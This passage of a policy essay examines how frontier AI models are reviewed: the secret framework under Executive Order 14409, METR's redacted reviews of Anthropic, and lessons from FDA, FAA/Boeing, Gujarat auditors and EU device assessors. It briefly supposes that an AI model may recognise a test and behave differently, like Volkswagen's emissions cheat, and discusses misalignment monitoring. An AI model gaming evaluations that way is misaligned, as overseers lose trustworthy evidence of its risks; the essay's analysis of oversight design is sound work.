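The European Medicines Agency goes further than the FDA by publishing the companies' own clinical reports. It began in 2016, suspended most of the work in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023. Drug companies sued over the release of such reports, and in 2020 the European Court of Justice upheld the agency's refusal to presume the reports confidential. A company that wants to withhold a passage must explain how releasing it would cause harm.

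American chemical law has moved in the same direction. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that about 95 per cent of companies' notices for new chemicals contained some information they claimed as confidential. These claims were easy to make, and the EPA seldom challenged them. Since 2016 companies have had to justify most claims when they make them, and most claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again. Claims covering manufacturing processes and customers' names are among the exceptions. The first claims reached the ten-year limit in June 2026. The law gives little confidentiality to health and safety studies, and it lets the EPA share confidential information with state officials and with doctors treating someone who has been exposed.

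| | New drugs (FDA) | New chemicals (EPA) | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Manufacturing methods secret | Exact identity often secret, with reasons | Secret |
| Test items | Trial plans public in outline | Standard methods public | Classified |
| Threshold | Legal standard public | Legal standard public | Classified |
| Results | Reviewers' analyses public after approval | Health and safety studies mostly public | Shared with developers "as appropriate" |
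| Decision and reasons | Public | Public | No duty to publish |

The older regimes keep the design secret but disclose most of what follows from it. The American arrangement for AI keeps all five secret, and the administration has made the rules of the review secret too.

### The framework under Executive Order 14409

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. Many observers had expected to read it, because the order classifies only the cyber tests and the threshold. An official told Axios that some things may be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

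The next day, the White House went through the text with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that uninvited companies knew nothing of the contents. Those invited could not scan or photograph the final document and were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Semafor reported that officials told the companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework, and that the White House gave no reason for keeping it private.

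The leaked details do not sound like state secrets. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August described secure storage for models, detailed logs of who uses them, limits on employees' access during the 30 days, and a review divided among several officials. The framework applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. One person told Axios in September that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A definition this vague gives developers no precise criteria to game, so fear of gaming cannot be the reason for keeping it confidential.

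Secrecy is also an odd choice for a voluntary scheme. Semafor found that people in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed would not volunteer, because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" in Fortune (2026). In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its standards for judging a model's risk to national security, which Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) described as opaque.

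On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for national security or confidentiality, but wanted it to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation. They warned that rules known only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

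By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that is a risk of capture but not yet a case of it. The big developers commented on the draft while others could not, and Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out smaller and open-source developers. But nobody has shown that the big developers asked for secrecy, or that the final text favours them. The framework reportedly exempts open models, which may benefit some of the companies left out of the preview. Outsiders cannot test the accusation of capture without the document, and neither can the administration's defenders.

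Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued four federal offices on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that with the rules undisclosed, the public could never examine a release in time, and that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) added that an administration that had retaliated against AI companies should not expect the public's blind trust.

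The government responded in mid-September with 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. On 13 October, Conner (2026) still listed basic unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. That question matters to the British institute, which also tests American models.

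The answer to the narrowed request came on 30 October and was a complete refusal, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the government's list of what it held back, 30 records with 60 pages in all:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
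- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in total, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early.

The claim about trusted partners is the most plausible of these. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists, which companies do keep private, and hackers would also be interested in a list of organisations with early access. Officials could still say how many partners there were and which industries they came from.

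The claims about the framework are weaker. Exemption 1 protects national security information only if it is properly classified, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) restated. Under strict conditions, officials may classify a document after someone has requested it, so the August remark suggesting that the framework was unclassified does not settle whether the exemption applies. But they may not classify a document to restrain competition or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. The Exemption 3 claim depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share about cyber threats. A procedure that officials wrote themselves does not easily fit that description.

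Exemption 5 protects the government's internal deliberations and the president's communications. It does not normally cover a policy once officials have adopted it. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to papers an agency had exchanged with outsiders pursuing their own interests. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the Obama administration had tried to withhold as a presidential communication. Protect Democracy may still lose, because judges usually defer to the executive on national security. A week after the refusal, the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds for refusing.

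### How far the case for secrecy reaches

Classified tests are sometimes unavoidable. A good test of a model's hacking ability might use a software flaw that the NSA knows about and the manufacturer has not fixed, and publishing the test would reveal the flaw to criminals. A biology test written by weapons experts could teach readers something dangerous. These risks justify withholding the test items and any results detailed enough to reveal them, but not the fact that the government tested a model or whether the model passed.

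Preventing gaming is a good reason to keep test items confidential. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test, whose driving pattern was public, and to cut pollution only during the test. The EPA told manufacturers it would add driving patterns that it would not disclose in advance, but it kept the emission limits public. An AI model may also recognise a test, so its testers could use the same remedy.

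The case for keeping thresholds confidential is less clear. The Federal Reserve publishes each bank's annual stress test results and the minimum capital it must hold. For years, it did not publish the full details of the models it uses to predict banks' losses, partly to prevent banks from arranging their books to suit the models. Banks sued in December 2024, arguing that they could not check the figures that set their capital requirements, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models.

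Only a developer can train its model to score just below the AI threshold, and the order lets officials tell developers where the threshold is, so hiding it from everyone else does not prevent gaming. Secrecy might still keep the exact figure from a foreign government. But a description in words, such as the ability to take over a well-defended company network without human help, would tell that government little it could not guess.

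The risk of theft is the strongest reason to keep the design confidential, and hackers can steal from the government as well as from developers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A reviewer that tests a model on the developer's premises and takes away only its findings holds less that can be stolen. The risk of theft doesn't justify withholding results or reasons, because anyone can already read a published summary.

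Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the framework with bank regulation, where people outside the banks know how regulators define a violation. The comparison is fair, but bank examiners are among the most secretive regulators. They keep their reports and ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because a bad rating might start a run on deposits. The closest equivalent for an AI model is an unrepaired weakness that attackers would rush to exploit, and that reason for secrecy ends once the weakness is fixed. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the manufacturer about 90 days to fix it before they publish, and reviewers could delay sensitive results in the same way.

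### Redaction by the developer

When a private evaluator reviews a developer under contract, the developer may decide what the public can read. The best example so far is METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026, which is useful mainly because METR was open about what was missing.

On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have got too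 favourable an impression and had no way of knowing it.

In its second assessment, on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

If a company has found ways to speed up its research, publishing them could speed up everyone's, including that of developers with worse safeguards. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell how much each motive contributed. Either motive would be enough under trade secret law, but safety reviewers need to distinguish them because they call for different remedies. Evidence that is dangerous in rivals' hands could still go to a government reviewer or a second evaluator, who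 could confirm that it supports the conclusion.

Anthropic cannot veto reports by METR's embedded staff, but their agreement lets it require narrow redactions. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors let it redact confidential information and request delays. These terms are far better than a right to suppress the report, but how well they protect the evaluator depends largely on who decides whether a redaction is narrow. If the developer decides, the evaluator's main protection is its freedom to describe what was left out, which METR used in both cases.

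### Who settles a disputed redaction

The European Medicines Agency lets drug companies propose redactions but makes the final decision. A company that disagrees can ask a court to stop publication, but it has to act quickly. In its first year of publishing, the agency accepted only about a quarter of the commercial redactions companies proposed. If the companies had made the final decision, they would presumably have kept all of them.

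American agencies follow a similar procedure under FOIA. They notify the company that submitted the information, consider its objections, and can then release the record unless the company sues. If the agency withholds the record, the person who requested it has to go to court, as Protect Democracy has found. The agency must at least list what it is withholding and explain why, and a judge may read the documents in private to check. But judges are slow by this industry's standards. Protect Democracy waited twelve weeks just for the refusal, and in that time OpenAI released one new model and shelved another.

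A specialised body, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, hears appeals over classified material. Its members come from several departments and the National Archives. It has released at least part of most of the documents that reached it, against the wishes of the agencies that had classified them, which suggests that agencies classify too much when nobody checks. The panel is even slower than the courts, and appeals can wait for years. All its members work for the executive branch, so it would be a poor judge of a document that embarrassed the president.

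A workable system for AI reviews could combine parts of these. The reviewer would send its report to the developer, which would have perhaps ten working days to propose redactions and explain the harm each would prevent. The reviewer would decide which redactions to accept. If the developer objected, an arbitrator would have another ten days to rule. The arbitrator would hold a security clearance, and neither side could dismiss them. The report would come out within a month, while the model was still current.

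Redactions should also expire. Confidentiality claims about chemicals expire after ten years, but that would be far too long for a model that is replaced within months. A one-year limit, renewable if the developer can show that disclosure would still cause harm, would protect a training method for most of its commercial life. Model weights and dangerous test items would need longer.

The arbitrator could get some cases wrong, and publishing a secret, unlike withholding one, cannot be undone. That is a reason to let the arbitrator withhold a disputed passage while it considers the case, but not to delay the rest of the report. Whatever the arbitrator decides, the reviewer should remain free to state how much of its evidence is missing and whether seeing it would change a reader's conclusion.

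## Who carries out the tests

Governments can have models tested by their own officials, by an outside organization such as METR, or by the developer's employees acting on the government's behalf, which is called delegation. METR's staff work for neither Anthropic nor the government, so METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence.

In drug approval and most other older regimes, the company produces the evidence and officials judge it. Officials have no stake in a product's sales, and in AI they can use classified knowledge that no company has. But they are hard to recruit when the companies pay far more. Delegation reduces the number of officials needed by letting the company's own engineers do much of the judging as well.

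### How the FAA delegates

The FAA has used manufacturers' employees in this way for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities elsewhere do the same. The FAA's current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005 and has been fully in force since 2009. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how it works.

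The FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees who act as the FAA's representatives. For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which certification tasks to delegate and which to keep. For each delegated task, a representative checks the evidence from the company's engineers and decides, on the FAA's behalf, whether the part meets the rules. The FAA reviews some of this work according to risk, issues the type certificate, and remains responsible for the outcome.

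The representatives are therefore supposed to serve the FAA while the company pays them to check their colleagues' work. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had roughly 1,500 people in its unit, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 40.

The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new or critical work for itself. But in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Defenders of the system could point to an excellent safety record, with one passenger death on American airlines between 2010 and 2018. That record is good evidence for delegation in general but weaker evidence for ODA, since most of the aircraft flying in those years were designed before the programme began.

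### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat differently on the wing and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

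In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. Over the same period, Boeing was making MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the aircraft, more powerful.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced what happened to the important facts about the software:

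- **The slow reaction.** In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- **The name.** Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013 employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring more certification work and more training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. A representative agreed.
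- **The sensor.** In 2015 a representative asked colleagues whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. In 2016 a representative also raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not pass them to the FAA.
- **The redesign.** In March 2016 managers let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

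Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Boeing told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. The FAA knew the software existed, but an international team of aviation authorities concluded that FAA engineers would not have learned from the certification documents which signals MCAS used or how much it could do. Boeing had also given the information in pieces to separate parts of the agency. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.

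Boeing had no duty to report the simulator result, and the committee acknowledges that some representatives who kept quiet did not violate FAA regulations or guidance. The system relied on representatives to volunteer bad news about their employer's product.

### Capture, lack of knowledge, or both

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blame the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" on regulatory capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, two crashes and a lenient regulator are not enough to prove capture. The public interest, at least, is fairly easy to define here, because the law sets airworthiness standards.

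MCAS itself is weak evidence of capture, because engineers who did not know how powerful the software was could not have passed it as a favour to Boeing. The international team thought that the FAA would probably have demanded a formal analysis if its staff had understood the system, and that the analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. A shortage of expertise also contributed. As early as 2012, government auditors found that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers to police companies under ODA.

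Two decisions about other parts are better evidence of capture. FAA specialists objected to Boeing's protection of the rudder cables on the 737 MAX and to its lightning protection on the 787. Managers overruled them in Boeing's favour. The agency had the knowledge it needed in both cases, so ignorance can't explain the decisions. The managers may have honestly thought their specialists too cautious. But in a draft FAA survey from February 2020, 56 per cent of staff in the certification service thought that there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety.

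The representatives were under pressure too. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a settlement with the FAA the previous year, Boeing had promised that the two people in charge of its unit would not advocate for the company.

Lack of knowledge and industry influence probably each explain different decisions. MCAS got through because the FAA knew too little about it. The agency knew so little partly because it had delegated so much, and industry's influence on that delegation is harder to separate from that of Congress, which in 2012 told the FAA to work with industry on streamlining certification. Delegation also makes the two problems reinforce each other, because an agency that stops doing the work gradually loses the people who could tell whether the company was doing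 it well.

### Boeing's delegated powers since 2020

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it and assign them advisers from its own staff. It may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Companies must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Managers who interfere with the people acting for the FAA risk civil penalties.

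The act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had given managers fewer chances to interfere, but that they could still retaliate against staff through pay and layoff rankings. By then a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight over Oregon because of a manufacturing fault, and the FAA had put more inspectors in Boeing's factories.

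The FAA has nevertheless continued to delegate work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. On 12 September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit that does the delegated work to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the member believed the aircraft did not meet the standards. Two weeks later the FAA said it would again let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each finished aircraft. The FAA had taken that task back in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing and the FAA would now issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

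Alternating weeks is a sensible precaution because the FAA can compare its own inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's inspectors. It suits a factory that builds dozens of nearly identical aircraft a month. Testing a frontier model is more like reviewing a new aircraft design, where every project is different and the plan may omit the important question. A developer's staff could reliably run a fixed set of hacking tasks for the government. But judging whether a strange result matters is much more like the MCAS decisions, and AI has no equivalent of the airworthiness standards to judge it by.

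### The Gujarat experiment

Outside assessors usually have an incentive to keep their clients, even though they have no product of their own to sell. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this incentive matters and what happens when a regulator changes it.

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

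Few people trusted the reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

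- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

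Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

Pollution also fell. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system, about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. The dirtiest plants cut emissions the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Honest audits would have reduced pollution less if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

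Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when the plant was not their client, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors. Gujarat had already tried certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion, but these had not been enough while plants chose and paid their auditors.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced all four together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without spot checks, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. The experiment also lasted only two years, so it cannot show whether plants would eventually have found ways around the new rules.

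### Europe's device assessors

The European Union relies on private assessors for medical devices. A company that wants to sell a pacemaker or other implant applies to a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to assess such devices. The company chooses and pays the body. Once the body certifies the device, the company can sell it throughout the EU.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, got its certificate from the German assessor TÜV Rheinland in 1997. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical grade it had declared. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected the company's business records, which might have shown what PIP was buying, and never had an implant tested. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March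 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland, the assessor, may not have known about the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the evidence before visits. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not generally oblige an assessor to make surprise visits, examine records or test devices unless it had evidence that something was wrong. The auditors in Gujarat recorded false numbers, whereas TÜV Rheinland checked a quality system that looked sound on paper and did not examine the product. The FDA did better in 2000, when it sent an inspector to PIP's factory about a different implant and then warned the company about serious manufacturing failures.

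Competition made matters worse. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a dangerously flawed hip implant and offered it to notified bodies, some of which were willing to help it onto the market.

The EU responded with surprise inspections and much stricter approval of assessors, in a law that took full effect in May 2021. The stricter approval improved the assessors but reduced their number. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified by then, compared with around 80 a decade earlier. Manufacturers waited so long for certificates that in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028 to prevent shortages in hospitals.

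### Assessors in the AI proposals

OpenAI proposes that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow federal safety requirements and their own safety frameworks. Developers above certain capability thresholds would also undergo regular technical assessments by organisations certified by CAISI. The assessments would cover the security of models, their use inside the company and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. CAISI would write the standards and give grants to new assessors.

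In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan notes that the developer would hire and pay the auditor, and suggests rotation and independent selection as remedies. The Gujarat evidence favours independent selection, since rotation was already compulsory there. Khan adds that the annual audit would not test whether the developer's public report was complete. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework could repeat TÜV Rheinland's mistake of approving the paperwork without examining the product.

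Anthropic proposes that, within six months of a law's passage, each covered developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, question the company, and publish a review stating where it disagreed. Lawmakers could license evaluators and require them to disclose their funding, shareholdings and board seats.

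The framework also warns of "evaluator shopping", where a company looks for the evaluator that will ask the least of it. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators on rigour and assign the best ones at random, "particularly in high-stakes cases". This is close to the Gujarat system, but Anthropic offers it as an option. Without random assignment, the developer would still choose its evaluator, and a licence would only exclude the worst candidates.

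Both companies would rely on private assessors, a profession that hardly exists yet in this field. Khan asks why the government should build one. The federal government uses accredited private assessors for cloud computing services because there are far too many services for officials to examine. She argues that officials could assess frontier models themselves, since there are only roughly five developers. That might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent, and it would keep the work close to the government's classified information.

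A simple calculation supports Khan's view. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and a team of ten spends a month testing each one. That is 200 person-months of work a year, or about 17 full-time testers. A government could afford that many, although it would need more when several models arrived together. Finding 17 people with the right skills would be harder, because many people with those skills now work for developers. Khan accepts that the government still lacks much of the talent, and that a mixture of official and private assessors may make sense as the number of models grows. Government testers also answer to politicians, which creates a risk to their independence.

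### Private regulators that compete for clients

Ball would go further and let private bodies write the rules as well as check compliance. A government commission would license several of these bodies. Each would publish its own safety standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. Those that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

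Ball hopes competition will keep costs down and encourage better methods, including using AI to test AI. The idea comes largely from *Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, developers would have to choose a regulator but could switch.

Developers might choose the most lenient private regulator, as some device makers did. To discourage this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke the licence of any regulator that negligently ignores its clients' failings. Every client would then lose its protection from lawsuits. Careful developers would avoid a lax regulator, because they could lose their own protection after another client's disaster.

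But the penalty comes only after the commission has discovered serious misconduct, possibly because of a catastrophe. It would also be awkward to use in a small market. If two of the five leading developers shared a regulator, revoking the regulator's licence would expose both developers to lawsuits at once, and the commission would expect heavy lobbying. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, American prosecutors were reluctant to put another big firm out of business, and in 2005 they settled with KPMG. Ball's penalty is milder, since developers under his proposal could continue to operate without a licence.

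*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. In its model, a regulator decides whether to spend money on good tests, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how careful to be. The companies behave safely if good tests are likely enough to catch unsafe behavior, but take risks if the tests are poor.

The payment rule determines which regulators prosper. In the invented figures below, good tests cost the regulator 1 unit per company, the government pays 3, and poor tests catch nothing.

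| The government pays 3 units | Regulator with good tests, safe companies | Regulator with poor tests, unsafe companies |
|---|---|---|
| For every company, whatever happens | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Only for catching an unsafe company | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Unless the regulator missed unsafe conduct | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |

If a government pays private regulators a flat fee, they earn more by spending less on tests. A bounty for each violation they catch also fails, because a good regulator deters the violations it would be paid to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend that the government pay regulators unless it finds that they missed unsafe conduct they should have caught. Of the three rules, only this one gives regulators a financial reason to test well.

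It works only if the government finds out what the regulator missed. Let q be the chance that it does, g the payment and c the cost of good tests. A careless regulator then keeps (1 − q) × g on average, and a careful one keeps g − c, so careful work pays better when

q > c ÷ g

With the figures above, the government must find more than a third of the failures, so a private market would still need capable government testers. The model assumes 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which makes it a poor guide to a market this small. But it does show that the wrong payment rule could ruin the scheme even if every regulator started out honest.

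### Gujarat's lessons when assessors are scarce

Few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and the same ones keep appearing. METR, for instance, has reviewed both OpenAI and Anthropic. In Gujarat, by contrast, more auditors wanted to join the new audit system than it had room for in both years, since it paid well.

Random assignment is a weaker safeguard when the pool of assessors is small. In the experiment's second year, 27 audit firms worked under the new system, so a plant's chance of drawing any particular one averaged less than 4 per cent. It had little reason to cultivate an auditor it might never see again. If five developers released 20 frontier models a year and these were randomly assigned to four assessors, each assessor would meet each developer about once a year. A developer could then build a relationship with all four, perhaps by offering them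 other work. Conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. If two of the four already had contracts with a developer, only the other two could test its models.

Having few auditors also weakens the threat of expelling one. A government with only four would lose a quarter of its capacity by dismissing a bad auditor, while a regulator with dozens would lose little. In the European device market, a shortage of assessors quickly became a reason to relax the rules.

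Even with a small pool of assessors, someone other than the developer can pay them, and their work can be spot-checked. Spot checks may be the most useful part of the Gujarat system for AI. CAISI could repeat a random fifth of an assessor's tests with far fewer people than it would need to run them all. It would have a 20 per cent chance of catching a single falsified result, and about an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one if there were ten. Models are also easier to recheck than factories. The engineers in Gujarat typically visited a plant ten days after the auditor, when its pollution might have changed, but a developer can preserve the exact version of a model that the assessor tested.

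Linking pay to accuracy would be harder. Pollution has standard units and methods, so a large gap between two readings suggests that someone was careless or lying. But two honest teams can reach different conclusions about an AI model because one found a better way to draw out a dangerous ability. A bonus for matching the government's result might encourage assessors to copy the government's methods, when a second tester is useful largely because it can try different ones.

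Spot checks also cannot show what an assessor missed by stopping early. To find out, the government's testers would have to continue the search themselves, which takes nearly as much skill as the original work. So even a scheme built on outside assessors needs some officials who could do the assessors' job.

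## Who pays the reviewers and where they work next

The salaries of officials who test frontier models can come from taxpayers, the developer under review or the industry as a whole. Many people with the skills to do this testing have worked for a developer or hope to later.

### How drug user fees work

Taxpayers paid for the FDA's review of new drugs until 1992. The agency was short of staff and companies often waited years for an answer, so Congress let it charge them user fees. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data. It also paid about $440,000 for each prescription drug it already had on the market, and these annual charges bring in roughly four-fifths of the total fee revenue.

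A drug company pays the FDA when it applies for approval and gets no refund if the agency rejects the drug. The law also fixes how much the FDA may collect each year, and the agency sets individual fees based on that total. Approving another drug therefore doesn't increase its budget.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites an estimate that fees funded 65 per cent of the FDA's work in 2022. The estimate is about right for the agency's work on human drugs, but fees cover somewhat less than half the budget of the whole agency, which also oversees food and much else. The estimate comes from Maryanne Demasi's investigation in the *BMJ*, which found higher shares abroad: 86 per cent at the British drug regulator, 89 at the European and 96 at the Australian.

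The FDA's power to charge fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the drug companies' trade associations over how much the companies will pay and what the agency will promise in return, mostly review deadlines. Congress then usually enacts the deal with few changes. The current deal runs until the end of September 2027. If Congress let it lapse, the FDA would have to dismiss a large part of its review staff, so the agency has more to lose from a failed negotiation than the companies do.

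The AI Now Institute objects that funding the FDA through company fees makes it answer to companies for how it spends their money and whether it meets its deadlines, and that the agency meets with industry far more often than with the public. This is a good objection, but AI Now overstates the link when it also suggests that a particular applicant's fee pays for a particular reviewer, because the fees go into a common account.

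### Speed and leniency

Reviews became faster. The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. But the fees may have helped only by paying for more reviewers. In 2003 Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found that approval times fell as the FDA's staff grew, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid the new staff.

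The evidence that fees bought leniency is weaker. A 2014 study in *Health Affairs* found that 26.7 per cent of drugs approved after the 1992 law received a new black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons within 16 years of approval, compared with 21.2 per cent of those approved before it. Withdrawals alone hardly changed. The Government Accountability Office put them at 3.1 per cent of new drugs in the eight years before the law and 3.5 per cent in the eight years after, and in 2005 Ernst Berndt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference.

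A comparison of two periods cannot isolate the effect of fees. The drugs differed between the periods, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to demand warnings, so some of the increase may reflect a stricter agency. Some may also come from the deadlines that companies obtained in exchange for paying fees, since drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. Congress could adopt either fees or deadlines without the other.

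The restrictions on how the FDA could spend the fees also did some harm. For the first ten years it could use them only for work before approval, so monitoring drugs already on sale had to compete for the rest of the agency's money. A similar rule would be a mistake for AI, because CAISI tests Chinese models after release and their developers would pay no American fee.

On balance, drug fees sped up reviews by paying for staff, and any leniency probably came more from the terms attached to the fees than from the money.

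### When the payer can leave

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States can apply only to the FDA, but American banks have had more choice of regulator. Before the 2008 crisis, a lender could move to a different federal supervisor by changing its legal form, and its fees moved with it. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. That office got its funding from fees on the lenders it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone supplied between 12 and 15 per cent of its revenue. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and two years later Congress passed a law abolishing the office.

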